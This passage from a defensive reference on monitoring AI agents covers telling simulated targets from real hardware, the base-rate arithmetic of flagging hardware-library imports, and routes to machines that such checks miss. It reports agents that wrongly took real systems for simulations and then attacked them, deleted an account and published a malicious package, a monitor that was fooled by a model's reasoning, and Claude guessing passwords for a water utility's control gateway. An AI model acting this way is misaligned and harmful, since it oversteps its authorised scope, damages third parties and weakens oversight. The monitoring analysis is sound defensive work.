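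```
esptool --port rfc2217://10.0.0.31:4000 write-flash 0x10000 conveyor.bin
```

Flashing the belt controller's firmware is routine during planned maintenance, when the belt is empty and a technician is beside it. Mid-shift, the same command stops the controller while it erases and rewrites the firmware, then restarts it with goods, and perhaps people, on the line. An unplanned update needn't be hostile. An engineer might have asked the agent to fix a fault quickly, or the agent might have found the fault itself and decided that new firmware was the obvious remedy.

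A flash shows that the agent reached the controller and changed its program, but not why. To investigate, a reviewer can use the plant's records to compare the file's hash with the approved release, and the time and address of the flash with the work order. Both have to match, because a matching hash rules out a tampered program but not a badly timed flash. The restart itself may cause damage, so a person or an automated check has to make the comparison before the erase begins. A tool server can allow time for this by pausing the upload. Vaughan's *Codex CLI for Embedded Systems* describes a PlatformIO server that can require approval before each upload.

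## Telling a simulator from a real machine

A simulator is software that stands in for a device and accepts the same commands, so telling it to flash a chip or start a motor has no physical effect. The water tank that García-Carrasco and colleagues used to test firmware was simulated, so a bad program could not have caused a real flood. A reviewer who knew that an agent's target was simulated could dismiss most hardware flags. But robotics and drone developers deliberately keep the difference between simulators and real machines out of their programs, so the reviewer usually has to look outside the program to find it.

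An import of pymavlink suggests that an agent is working with drones, but it doesn't show whether the drone is real or simulated. Simulators copy the device's interface so that the control program can import the same library in both cases. Developers test in simulation first because a crash there damages nothing, and they want to fly the aircraft with exactly the same program because any line they changed would be untested.

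### Flight code on a desktop computer

Drone developers mostly use software-in-the-loop simulation, or SITL. ArduPilot's *SITL Simulator (Software in the Loop)* describes using an ordinary C++ compiler to build the autopilot code as a program that runs on a PC instead of a flight controller. The program is the real autopilot running in simulated surroundings. It calculates an output for each motor and sends it to a flight dynamics model, which works out how an aircraft would move. The model returns the new position and speed as sensor readings, the autopilot corrects its outputs, and the loop repeats. The script `sim_vehicle.py` starts ArduPilot's SITL simulation.

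According to PX4's *Simulation*, the command `make px4_sitl gz_x500` builds the PX4 autopilot, starts the Gazebo simulator with a multi-rotor drone, and connects them. The two run in lockstep, so a developer can speed up a flight or pause it to step through the code.

Other programs reach the simulated drone through PX4's normal MAVLink module. By default, ground-control software listens for it on network port 14550, and programs written with libraries such as MAVSDK listen on port 14540. The messages have the same format as a real aircraft's, and the simulated drone accepts the same commands to arm, take off and land.

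### Simulated robots and factory controllers

When a ROS 2 program publishes a speed for a wheeled robot, the Gazebo simulator can receive it instead of the motor driver and turn simulated wheels. For robots with joints, developers often use ros2_control, a framework that connects the program that plans a movement to the motors that carry it out. The robot's description file lists the joints and names a plugin, the piece of code that carries commands to them. In an example from ros2_control, the plugin is `gz_ros2_control/GazeboSimSystem`, which moves a simulated cart along a rail. To drive a real robot, a developer names the manufacturer's plugin instead. The controller needs no code changes, according to the teaching page *ROS 2 Control Integration*.

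A PLC is easier to imitate than a drone, because other programs interact with it only by reading and writing numbers. pymodbus includes a server that answers Modbus requests from a stored table of register values, and python-snap7 includes one for the Siemens protocol. More elaborate simulators, such as Siemens' PLCSIM Advanced, run the plant's actual control program.

A single reply doesn't show whether a PLC is real, but a series of replies might. If a script starts a pump on a simple simulator, the pump's register changes but the tank level doesn't, because the simulator doesn't model the water. This test isn't reliable either, since a better simulator does model the water, and the level in a real tank stays flat if someone has closed a valve. Some controller software also runs both with and without real equipment. OpenPLC, a free program, can run on a laptop with nothing attached or on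 a Raspberry Pi wired to real valves.

### One telemetry reader, two targets

This program prints a drone's altitude in metres:

```
from pymavlink import mavutil
link = mavutil.mavlink_connection('udpin:localhost:14540')
link.wait_heartbeat()
msg = link.recv_match(type='GPS_RAW_INT', blocking=True)
print(msg.alt / 1000)
```

The second line waits for a connection on port 14540 of the same computer, where PX4's simulator normally sends its messages. The third waits for a heartbeat, a short message that a drone sends about once a second to signal that it is present. The last two lines take one GPS message and convert its altitude from millimetres.

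To read from a real aircraft on a USB cable, the developer changes only the text in quotation marks. MAVLink's guide to the library gives `/dev/ttyUSB0` as the setting for a Linux computer. The function also accepts a file, so the developer could instead read the altitude from the log of an old flight.

The program only listens, so it is harmless with any of these settings. But if the agent added a line to arm the motors, that line would also be the same for the simulator and the aircraft. It would change a few numbers in the simulator, but could start the propellers on the aircraft.

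If the connection setting is written in the code, a reviewer can read it there. Many programs take it from outside, for example with `os.environ['DRONE']`, which looks up a value set before the program starts. The same file, with the same hash, can then run against a simulator one day and an aircraft the next. To tell which one it used, a reviewer would need the command that started the program or a record of the connections it opened.

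### When the address misleads

Even a visible setting can point the wrong way. DroneKit's *Connecting to a Vehicle*, the guide to another Python drone library, lists `127.0.0.1:14550` as the setting for a simulator. The address 127.0.0.1, also called localhost, always means the computer the program is running on. But ArduPilot's *Telemetry Forwarding* shows how to send a real drone's messages to the same address and port:

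```
mavproxy.py --master=/dev/ttyACM0 --baudrate 115200 --out 127.0.0.1:14550
```

MAVProxy, a ground-control program, opens the autopilot's device file and relays its messages over the local network connection. An agent's script that uses this connection reaches the aircraft without opening the device file. The device's name may not appear in the log, because MAVProxy can find an attached autopilot by itself if the user omits the `--master` option.

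On some aircraft, software normally reaches the motors through a local address. Auterion's *Mavlink Routing and Endpoints* lists three ports at 127.0.0.1 reserved for custom applications on the company's onboard computer. A router program passes messages from these ports to the flight controller, so an agent working on that computer can command the real drone through localhost.

Port numbers have the same weakness. MAVSDK's *Connecting to Systems (Vehicles)* uses `udpin://0.0.0.0:14540` in an example and describes the port as the standard one for PX4's simulator, but an older version of the MAVSDK guide calls it the most common way to connect to PX4 over Wi-Fi. With the example address, the program listens on all of the computer's network connections, so it can command whichever drone sends messages to that port, simulated or real.

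Settings that look real can also lead to a simulator. PX4's documentation describes several ways to run the simulator on one computer and use it from another, so the script may contain an ordinary network address. In hardware-in-the-loop simulation, PX4 runs on a real flight controller, receives simulated sensor readings and blocks all motor outputs. A script could open a real device file, send a take-off command and get a normal response, even though nothing can move. Once somebody takes the board out of this mode, the same script could start the motors.

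### Other clues

Some evidence lies outside the connection setting, and each piece of it has innocent exceptions.

| Clue | Suggests a simulator | Suggests a real machine | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch file | starts Gazebo | gives a robot's network address | options typed at the start can override it |
| ROS 2 clock | `use_sim_time` is on | `use_sim_time` is off | also on when replaying recorded data |
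| Running processes | Gazebo or `sim_vehicle.py` | a manufacturer's driver | a simulator can stay open while a script drives a real robot |
| Calibration | none | turning a drone to set its compass, finding an arm's joint limits | a machine calibrated last week needs none today |
| Arming | safety checks switched off | waiting for a person to press a safety switch | simulated drones need arming too |

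A launch file starts all of a ROS 2 robot's programs together and gives each its settings. Developers often write one file for both the simulator and the real robot, with an option to choose between them, so a reviewer needs the full launch command as well as the file. When the `use_sim_time` setting is on, programs take the time from messages that the simulator publishes instead of from the computer's clock, because a simulation can run slowly or pause. The setting doesn't affect where commands go, so if someone leaves it on by mistake, a real robot may behave oddly but can still move.

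Calibration is a fairly good sign of a real machine, because simulated sensors usually start out correct. Bercik's robot arm began with calibration movements, which a simulated arm would hardly have needed. But developers sometimes run calibration in a simulator to test the calibration code.

Speed may be the clue least likely to mislead. If an agent's log shows ten minutes of flight data arriving in one minute, the data must come from a simulator running faster than real time or from a recording, not from a live aircraft. But many simulations run at normal speed, so a log with ordinary timing could come from either a simulator or a real aircraft.

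Settling the matter requires tracing the connection to its end. On the agent's computer, an administrator can find which process is exchanging messages with the script, then list the device files and network connections that process has open. If the process is MAVProxy and it has `/dev/ttyACM0` open, a physical board is connected, though it could still be in hardware-in-the-loop mode. This check works only while the connection exists and only on computers the administrator controls.

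A person in the room, such as the researcher who plugged the laptop into the robot dog for Ilie and colleagues, may not need these signs to tell whether the machine is real.

### Strands Robots and the one-word switch

In Strands Robots, an open-source Python library, a single argument switches an agent from a simulated robot to a real one. In Strands Agents' *Robots working together*, `Robot("ur10e")` starts a simulation of an industrial arm on an ordinary laptop. If the developer adds `mode="real"`, the same agent code drives the physical arm. The package, the import and the instruction to the agent, such as loading a bracket into a fixture, all stay the same.

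A reviewer can check this design more easily than a network address. The simulator is the default, and a developer who wants the real arm normally has to write the word "real". A text search will find that word unless the program takes the mode from a variable.

The search is less useful once the developer turns on the library's mesh, a network over which robots broadcast their presence and state. Simulated and real robots can share a mesh, and an agent with the right tool can send any of them an instruction in plain language. Suppose a script creates a simulated arm, joins the mesh and sends "the mobile robot" an instruction to fetch a bin of parts. If a colleague's real mobile robot is on that mesh, it could drive off to get them, although nothing in the script indicates that a real robot is involved. The tool can also trigger an emergency stop for the whole fleet, so a test in simulation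 might halt machines that people are using.

The environment variable `STRANDS_MESH_BACKEND` sets how messages travel, for example directly over the local network or through Amazon's cloud, and doesn't indicate whether the robots are simulated or real. Strands Agents is adding the Model Hardware Standard as an option. In the pre-release version, a simulation can appear on that standard's network just as a robot would. A log of "read" and "write" commands could then include both real and simulated devices, and a reviewer would need labels in the log to tell them apart.

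### EmbedGym's virtual circuit boards

*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a simulated electronics bench. Its emulators run the same compiled firmware a person would flash onto a physical board. They connect to software models of 41 sensors, displays and other parts, to a circuit simulator, and to virtual Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices. The agent controls the bench with three commands: `set` changes a physical condition such as temperature, `do` triggers an event such as a button press, and `read` returns what the hardware is doing, such as the text on a display.

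The researchers tested eight models on 598 tasks. Each model attempted every task at three levels of access, for a total of 14,352 runs. Hidden tests checked how the final firmware behaved.

| What the agent could use | Runs that passed |
|---|---|
| Compiler only | 79.9% |
| Compiler, plus the firmware's printed output | 80.8% |
| The full virtual bench | 89.1% |

When the agents had only the compiler to check their work, 99.7% of their firmware compiled, but about a fifth of it then failed. Adding the firmware's printed output barely helped, because a fault can go unnoticed when a sensor's surroundings don't change. In one task, the agent's mistake left a light sensor unable to measure ultraviolet, so the firmware kept printing a UV reading of zero. Zero is also the correct reading indoors, and the agent accepted it. With the full bench, the agent set the UV level to 1,500, saw that the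 firmware still printed zero, and fixed the fault.

Results on the virtual bench also closely match those on real hardware. For each of 30 tasks, Zhao and colleagues chose one program that passed in simulation and one that failed, then flashed all 60 onto physical boards. The results matched in 59 cases. In the other, firmware that failed in simulation appeared to work on the board because a cheap copy of a compass chip tolerated a mistake that the original chip's datasheet rules out. All 30 passing programs worked on the real boards, but with so small a sample, the true failure rate for such programs could still be as high as about 10%.

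With simulation this faithful, an agent's use of only a simulator is weaker evidence that it wasn't preparing to command hardware. The agent can finish nearly all the preparation on virtual boards and leave only the flash, which takes one command. Preparing this way is also cheap, since GPT-6 Luna passed 89.0% of the tasks with the full bench at an average cost of about a quarter of a cent each. Most people who use such a tool will be students and engineers without a board to hand, so it makes more sense to watch what happens to the finished firmware than to treat the simulation as suspicious.

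The agent's records might not show that the bench was virtual. In the experiments, the agent worked in one container and sent its firmware to the simulator in another. Zhao and colleagues note that a rig of physical boards accepting the same three commands could replace the simulator without changing anything for the agent. The compiled firmware is no better as evidence, because the benchmark's build tools add a small piece of code that signals to the emulator when the main program starts, and the researchers also flashed firmware from those tools onto real boards.

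### What the agent believes about its target

An agent can also be wrong about whether its target is real. The best-documented cases are the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, all of which involved computer systems rather than machinery.

Each incident took place in a cybersecurity exercise built by the same outside partner. The model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. In the first three cases, Anthropic had told the models that their environment was a simulation. In all four, it had told them that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. None of the prompts listed which systems the models were allowed to attack.

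Claude Mythos 5 came close to noticing that it was on the real internet. When it met the bot protection on PyPI's registration page, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it decided that the internet was probably simulated, and it went on to publish its malicious package. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses the model had received, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said that it was seeing such signs in about 1% of its actions.

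After its assigned target shut down, the internal research model ran tests and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then broke into another organisation's system. When Anthropic replayed those tests, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

The other two models mistook outside systems for part of the exercise, though neither called them simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 made this mistake partly because a real company had almost the same name as the fictional one. The model downloaded user records and deleted an account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 mistook a stranger's computer for part of the exercise. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work.

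Code that looks meant for a simulator does not prove that the target is one. Neither does a prompt that describes a simulation, or an agent's statement that it is in one. In the Mythos 5 incident, the prompt and the model's statements both described a simulation, but the model's package still reached real computers. Code that commands hardware could be written on the same mistaken assumption, so it is no better as evidence. If an agent runs a script called `sim_test.py`, connects to localhost and notes that it is "testing in Gazebo", a reviewer still has to find out what is at the other end of the connection.

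These rates can't be used to estimate how often an agent would mistake a real robot for a simulated one. Anthropic had asked the models to attack something and had removed the usual cyber safeguards, and the percentages come from replaying a few unusual sessions.

An agent's mistaken belief that its environment is simulated can also mislead the monitor. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 session through a monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. But in the internal research model's session, the monitor flagged nothing in the actions and their results, and caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. A monitor for hardware commands could reasonably check each session with and without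 the reasoning, and identify the target from connection records instead of from the agent.

The agent could also get clearer information about whether a system is real. When Anthropic added a line to a tool's output saying the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 abandoned its original way of uploading the package in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came right before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. If agents respond similarly to hardware, a driver that labels every reply as coming from a real arm would be safer than a single warning at the start of the session.

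## How common harmless hardware code is, and what one flag is worth

A rule that flags any agent session that imports pymodbus will flag both someone building a home energy dashboard and someone attacking a pump. To judge how seriously to take the flag, a reviewer needs to know how often each kind of session triggers it and each kind's base rate, which is its share of all agent sessions, flagged or not. Nobody seems to have published a base rate for hardware work by agents. The nearest evidence comes from studies of the libraries agents use in ordinary software projects and from package download counts.

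### Libraries in agents' pull requests

A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a project's code, which the project's maintainers can accept or reject. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests from five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The agent added at least one import in 29.5% of them, but it added a dependency, meaning a new entry in the project's list of required packages, in only 1.3%.

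| Language | Pull requests | Added any import | Imported an external library | Added a dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 40.0% | 38.1% | 0.1% |
| Python | 7,190 | 37.8% | 26.6% | 2.8% |
| Go | 10,107 | 12.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| C# | 1,983 | 45.5% | 37.2% | 6.1% |
| All four | 26,760 | 29.5% | 21.8% | 1.3% |

The overall figures depend heavily on the mix of languages. More than a third of the pull requests were in Go, where agents rarely imported anything, and without Go the share with an import would be about 40%. The hardware libraries in this reference are mostly for Python, so the Python row is the relevant one. Its 37.8% includes standard library modules, but pySerial, pymodbus and the others are external, so 26.6% is the better comparison.

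In Python, agents imported external libraries nearly ten times as often as they added dependencies, probably because most projects already listed the libraries the agent needed. A check on dependency files alone would therefore raise far fewer flags than a check on imports, but it would miss most hardware work in a project that already depends on pymodbus. If an agent changes a read into a write in a file that already imports python-snap7, it adds no import, so a check on new imports would miss the change and Twist and Zhang's method would not count it.

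The 1.3% is uncertain. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, studied the larger collection from which Twist and Zhang took their sample. They found 53,277 dependency changes by agents, of which 45%, or about 24,000, were additions, while Twist and Zhang found 2,128 additions. Part of the gap is due to Singla and colleagues' wider coverage, which included 33,596 pull requests and seven package ecosystems. But they also found about nine times as many additions per pull request, so the two teams must have counted differently or found very different habits in the ecosystems that only one of them covered. Until someone reconciles the two counts, it is safer to rely on neither number and say only that agents add dependencies much less often than they add imports.

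### What a pull request leaves out

Both studies use AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests on GitHub (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). The dataset includes the code changes for only 33,596 of them (3.6%), all from projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Personal projects like Bercik's robot arm and Zulali's Jeep would rarely get that many.

A pull request also contains only what the agent chose to keep. It leaves out packages the agent installed for ten minutes to try something, and it may leave out test scripts like the ones Codex wrote for tsp's Modbus board. Throwaway code matters at least as much as finished code to an observer of live sessions, and AIDev can't show how much of it there is.

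Twist and Zhang also left out hardware work in C and C++, which most firmware is written in, and in Rust, which they dropped because they couldn't tell its external libraries from a project's own. They ignored lock files, so they would miss an indirect dependency such as pySerial in a project that lists only pyFirmata.

All of these gaps probably make hardware code look rarer than it is in coding sessions. But many agent sessions involve no code, such as those where the agent edits a letter or books a flight, and counting them would lower the base rate across all sessions. The data is also old. Li and colleagues stopped collecting on 1 August 2025, and Twist and Zhang suspect that agents avoided new dependencies partly because they struggled to install packages, which current agents have much less trouble doing.

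### A ceiling for each hardware library

No published study of agents' work seems to have counted hardware libraries, but Twist and Zhang's results give a rough ceiling on how often agents use any one of them. They list the ten external libraries that agents imported most in each language. Python's list runs from the testing tool pytest, in 812 pull requests, to yaml, which reads settings files, in 52. None of the ten is a hardware library, so each hardware library appeared in at most 52 of the 7,190 Python pull requests, or 0.7%. The tenth entry in the list of new dependencies appeared 12 times, which gives a ceiling of 0.2% for adding any one hardware library as a new dependency.

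The true figures are probably far lower. Agents imported 948 different external Python libraries, and those outside the top ten appeared in only about three or four pull requests each on average. The ceiling applies to each library separately, so a check for thirty hardware libraries could still fire more often than any one of them appears.

A researcher could replace this estimate with a proper count fairly easily. AIDev is public and Twist and Zhang have released their code, so the count would only require searching the results for names such as `serial`, `pymodbus` and `rclpy`. The dataset lacks the code changes for 96% of pull requests but includes their titles and descriptions. Searching those for words like "Arduino" would give at least a hint of how common hardware work is in less popular projects.

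### Download counts

PyPI's download records cover everyone who installs a package, not just agents, so they roughly measure each library's ordinary use. Three undated counts for pySerial differ by a factor of two. ecosyste.ms' *pyserial* gives 7.3 million downloads a month, PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to pynput* gives 11.0 million, and DepScope's *pyserial* gives 3.4 million a week, which would be nearly 15 million a month.

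The pepy.tech pages for *pymodbus* and *dronekit* give 30-day download totals, and the *pymodbus* total dates from October 2026 or later. The DepScope pages for *esptool* and *pymavlink* give weekly totals, so the table shows their 30-day equivalents.

| Package | Approximate downloads a month | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| pyserial | 11,000,000 | PyPI Stats |
| pymodbus | 1,470,000 | pepy.tech |
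| esptool | 1,240,000 | DepScope |
| pymavlink | 480,000 | DepScope |
| dronekit | 4,700 | pepy.tech |

None of these numbers is a count of people. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* gives inaccuracy as one reason PyPI doesn't display download counts. Pip keeps copies of packages it has already fetched, so a second install on the same computer may go uncounted. Some organisations run mirrors, which are copies of the whole index. A mirror lowers the count when people install from it, but it also downloads each new release automatically. PyPI Stats warns that these automatic downloads make a package's total jump on release days.

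Automated builds probably distort the counts most. Many projects test every change on a fresh virtual computer, which may download all the required packages each time. A project that runs 100 such builds a day would add 3,000 downloads a month, so two such projects could account for dronekit's monthly total. Version 3.1.0 of pymodbus still makes up 5% of its recent downloads, although the install command normally fetches the current version, 3.16.1. A likely explanation is that automated systems repeatedly reinstall the older version.

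Growth in downloads is equally hard to interpret. ecosyste.ms' *pymodbus* lists an earlier count of 510,350 downloads a month, about a third of the latest figure. More people may be using Modbus, agents may be installing the package in short-lived sandboxes, or the two sites may count automated downloads differently.

PyPI download counts can also understate how many computers have a library. ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage : pypi : pyserial* lists 710 published container images that include pySerial, with about 1.15 billion downloads in total. Home Assistant, a home automation system with an obvious use for serial ports, accounts for 688 million of these. Another 328 million are for a container that runs Deluge, a BitTorrent file-sharing program that has no use for serial ports. An agent that starts this container to share a file will have pySerial on its system without having asked for it.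 The download from PyPI happened only once, when somebody built the image.

Even with these distortions, the download counts differ enough to be useful. pySerial gets more than 2,000 times as many downloads as dronekit, a gap that builds and mirrors are unlikely to explain. A rule that fires whenever pySerial is present will regularly flag harmless work in almost any large group of developers, while one that fires on dronekit rarely will. But a rule with few false alarms doesn't necessarily catch many of the worrying sessions, and the dronekit rule will miss almost every drone project because most of them use something else.

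### How a flag changes the odds

To turn these rates into a judgement about a single flag, a reviewer can use Bayes' rule, which describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to derive by counting. Call a session worrying if it needs a person's attention, for example because an agent is preparing to command a machine that nobody has authorised it to use. Suppose there are W worrying sessions and H harmless ones, and a check flags a fraction h of the worrying sessions and a fraction f of the harmless ones. The check then produces W × h real flags and H × f false ones. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a flag is real:

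(W × h) ÷ (H × f) = (W ÷ H) × (h ÷ f)

W ÷ H is the prior odds, or how common worrying sessions were relative to harmless ones before the check ran. h ÷ f is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more often the check fires in a worrying session than in a harmless one. The result is the posterior odds, so the rule is usually written as:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, ten of a million agent sessions are worrying, and a check on hardware imports catches eight of the ten. The prior odds that a session is worrying are 10 to 999,990, or about 1 to 100,000. How much a flag changes those odds depends on where the agents work.

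| Deployment | Harmless sessions flagged | False flags | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a flag is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General software development | 0.5% | 5,000 | 160 | 1 in 626 |
| Work where hardware has no place | 0.001% | 10 | 80,000 | 8 in 18 |
| Robotics teams | 60% | 600,000 | 1.3 | 1 in 75,000 |

In general software development, the check produces 5,008 flags, of which eight are real. A flag makes a session about 160 times as likely to be worrying, but worrying sessions are so rare that a flagged one is still almost certainly harmless. If a person spent five minutes on each flag, the review would take about 417 hours, or 52 hours for every real case. That might be worth the time if the real cases involve pumps in chemical plants, but clearly not if they involve hobby servos.

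The second deployment might be an agent that processes insurance claims. With ten harmless flags in a million sessions, nearly half of all flags are real, and a person should read every one. But harmless flags could easily outnumber the real ones by hundreds to one again if the check counts pySerial installed as an indirect dependency, or if the agents run in a ready-made container that includes it.

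In the robotics teams, 60% of harmless sessions import a hardware library because the work requires it. A flag there raises the odds that a session is worrying by only a third, which is too little to act on. The import may still be very good evidence that the agent is about to move a robot, but moving robots is what the team wants it to do. The same import can thus have a high likelihood ratio for preparation and one close to 1 for lack of authorisation, so anyone who quotes a figure for an indicator should state which of the two it refers to.

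The absence of a flag is also evidence, though usually weak. In general software development, the check passed 994,992 sessions, two of them worrying. An unflagged session therefore has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of being worrying, compared with 1 in 100,000 for a session chosen at random. In the robotics teams, the chance falls only to 1 in 200,000.

The prior affects what a flag is worth as much as the accuracy of the check does. If 1,000 of the million sessions in the first deployment were worrying instead of ten, and nothing else changed, about one flag in seven would be real. A plant owner who has just read the agencies' warning about Siemens controllers has reason to assume a higher prior than usual, and can reasonably investigate a flag that another company would ignore.

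The 0.5% rate would mean 36 Python pull requests with a hardware import in Twist and Zhang's sample. That is below the upper bound for a single library, and a long list of libraries might reach it, but 0.5% could be ten times too high for companies that build only websites. No measurement supports the rate of ten worrying sessions per million.

Anthropic's search for further break-ins provides real figures for agents, though it concerned internet access rather than hardware. The first scan flagged 1.9% of the transcripts, and Claude's review of those 9.2 million flags found nothing as serious as the four incidents already known. If each incident counts as one transcript, about one flag in 2.3 million was real. Even if it catches every real case, a scan that flags 1.9% of harmless transcripts can't have a likelihood ratio above about 52, so Claude's review had to separate the few real cases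 from millions of false alarms.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Programs that search a network's logs for signs of a break-in have the same problem. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied Bayes' rule to them. In Axelsson's example, a system produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from attacks. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that recognises all 20 must flag no more than one in every 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited more by its ability to avoid false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

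In the invented example, reducing false alarms also helps more than catching more real cases. If the check in general software development caught all ten worrying sessions instead of eight, the chance that a flag is real would rise from 1 in 626 to 1 in 501. If it still caught only eight but raised half as many false alarms, the chance would rise to 1 in 314. Better detection can add at most two cases, while there are 5,000 false alarms to remove.

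The same arithmetic applies to hardware indicators, because it doesn't depend on what the check is looking for. The false-flag rate does depend on the unit being counted. Axelsson counted log records and the example above counts sessions, but many monitors check each command an agent runs. If a rule wrongly flags one command in 10,000 and the errors are independent, about 2% of harmless 200-command sessions will contain at least one false flag. That is four times the rate of the 0.5% check, even though the rule seems very accurate for single commands.

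The comparison is weaker in how false alarms arise, because harmless hardware code is concentrated in particular places, while the arithmetic assumes that false alarms are scattered at random through harmless activity. A developer who imports pymodbus today will probably import it again tomorrow, so a few projects may produce most of the flags. An organisation can therefore list the projects that are expected to use hardware and exempt them from flags, which might move everyone else from the first row of the table towards the second. But an unauthorised command from the robotics team's own project would then raise no flag, even though agents have the best access to machines in projects like that one.

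### Scanners for malicious packages

*A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2022) measured error rates for a related kind of check, tools that PyPI's administrators could use to find malicious packages. The tools wrongly flagged between 15% and 97% of harmless packages. When the researchers made the rules stricter to reduce these false alarms, the tools missed too many malicious packages to be useful. Some checks flagged a larger share of harmless packages than of malicious ones. Their likelihood ratio is below 1, so a flag from one of them is slight evidence that the package is safe.

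The researchers also interviewed the administrators, who considered even a 0.01% false-alarm rate too high because people publish so many packages. In the invented example, that rate would produce 100 false flags for eight real ones. Whether this is too many depends on how many people can read the flags, and PyPI has few.

The 15% to 97% range is a poor estimate for hardware checks. Malware scanners look for suspicious behaviour, such as code that contacts a server during installation, and many harmless packages do the same things. A search for `import pymodbus` is much more exact. Apart from mix-ups like the one between pyserial and the unrelated package called serial, a match nearly always means the library is there. Nearly all of the search's false alarms come from the next step, when someone infers from the library that the session needs attention. The malware scanners also date from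 2022, before AI models could read a whole package and explain what it does, so newer ones may do considerably better.

The likelihood ratio below 1 is the result that applies best to hardware libraries. It could occur there if attackers avoid published libraries because they expect them to be monitored, while hobbyists and engineers keep using them openly. An import of pymodbus would then be slight evidence that a session is harmless. The Siemens advisory suggests that the attackers it describes had not started avoiding published libraries by August 2026, since they were still using snap7.

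### Measuring the rates

An organisation that runs agents can estimate a proposed check's false-alarm rate by running it on old session logs and counting the flags, without waiting for published figures or working out what each session was for. Because worrying sessions are so rare, nearly every flag will be false, and the share of sessions flagged will be almost the same as the false-alarm rate. In the first row of the invented example, which covers a million sessions, 5,000 of the 5,008 flags are false.

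Showing that a false-alarm rate is very low takes a lot of logs, however. If a check flags none of n harmless sessions, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. An organisation would need 600 harmless sessions without a flag to show that the rate is under 0.5%, and 300,000 to show that it is under 0.001%, as in the second row. A small company can't establish the lower rate from its own records, even if it has never seen a false alarm.

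The share of worrying sessions that a check catches is harder to measure, because there are so few real ones to test it on. If a check catches eight out of ten, the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. That uncertainty changes the odds by only a factor of about two, while the false-alarm rates in the table differ by a factor of 60,000. The source of the ten cases is a more serious problem. An organisation would probably have to stage them by asking an agent to command a test device without permission. If the people who design the test expect agents to use pymodbus and pySerial, most of their cases will contain those libraries, and the check will appear to catch more than it would in practice.

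## Hardware access that library checks do not see

A test that uses only pymodbus and pySerial leaves out sessions where an agent reaches a machine without any known hardware library. Those sessions may not be rare, because a library is mostly a convenience. It handles every message type in a protocol and the quirks of many devices, but a program that changes one setting needs only a small part of that.

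Many device protocols are also public. Dragos, an industrial security company, describes Modbus as an open protocol, and Forescout notes that it doesn't require authentication, so a program can use it without credentials. The messages can be very short, like the three bytes that turn the servo. A capable programmer can write the part of a protocol they need from its specification, and Claude has helped write a whole S7 library that way.

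A search that finds no listed library names therefore proves little. If half of all worrying sessions use no library on the list, finding none lowers the odds that a session is worrying by about half at most.

### Through a web page or another computer

An agent may not need to write protocol code either. Many devices have a web page for changing their settings, and an agent can fill in that page with the same tools it uses for any other website. As with a wrapper, the software that communicates with the machine runs behind the page. An agent that can log in to an engineer's computer can also use the control software already installed there.

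According to Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE*, attackers cut off power to 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours in December 2015. They entered the office networks of three power companies, moved from there into the control networks and studied how the operators worked. Malware got them in and slowed the recovery, but they used the companies' own control software to disconnect the substations. A search of the attackers' computers for protocol libraries could have missed the preparation for those disconnections. It might have found traces of another part of the attack, in which they destroyed communication devices with malicious firmware.

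### The Monterrey water utility

In January 2026 an AI model tried the web-page route at a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how an intruder broke into the utility's office network and later tried to reach its operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. The intruder had Anthropic's Claude plan the intrusion and write, test and refine the tools, and had OpenAI's GPT models process the collected data and write reports in Spanish.

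Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports that one campaign hit the utility and 11 government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Another security company, Gambit Security, recovered the intruder's files in late February and asked Dragos to help with those from the utility.

Dragos analysed more than 350 items, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The central one was a 17,000-line Python program written entirely by Claude. Its 49 modules had functions such as mapping networks, collecting passwords and searching databases, and Claude kept revising them as parts failed. The techniques were already public, but Claude did in hours what would normally have taken days or weeks.

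Once inside the office network, the intruder told Claude to gather information about the utility's internal systems. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* stresses that the intruder never asked Claude to look for OT. Claude found a server running vNode, an industrial gateway that passes data between a plant's equipment and its office computers. Staff can monitor and control the equipment through the gateway's web page. Although nobody had told Claude anything about industrial systems, it recognised what the gateway was, rated it as a valuable target because of its connection to critical infrastructure, and recommended going after it.

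The gateway's login page required a single password. Claude researched the manufacturer's documentation, assembled lists of default passwords and others specific to the utility, and ran two rounds of automated guesses, all of which failed. The intruder went back to stealing data from other systems, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) reports that the attempt to reach the OT began within hours of the entry into the office network.

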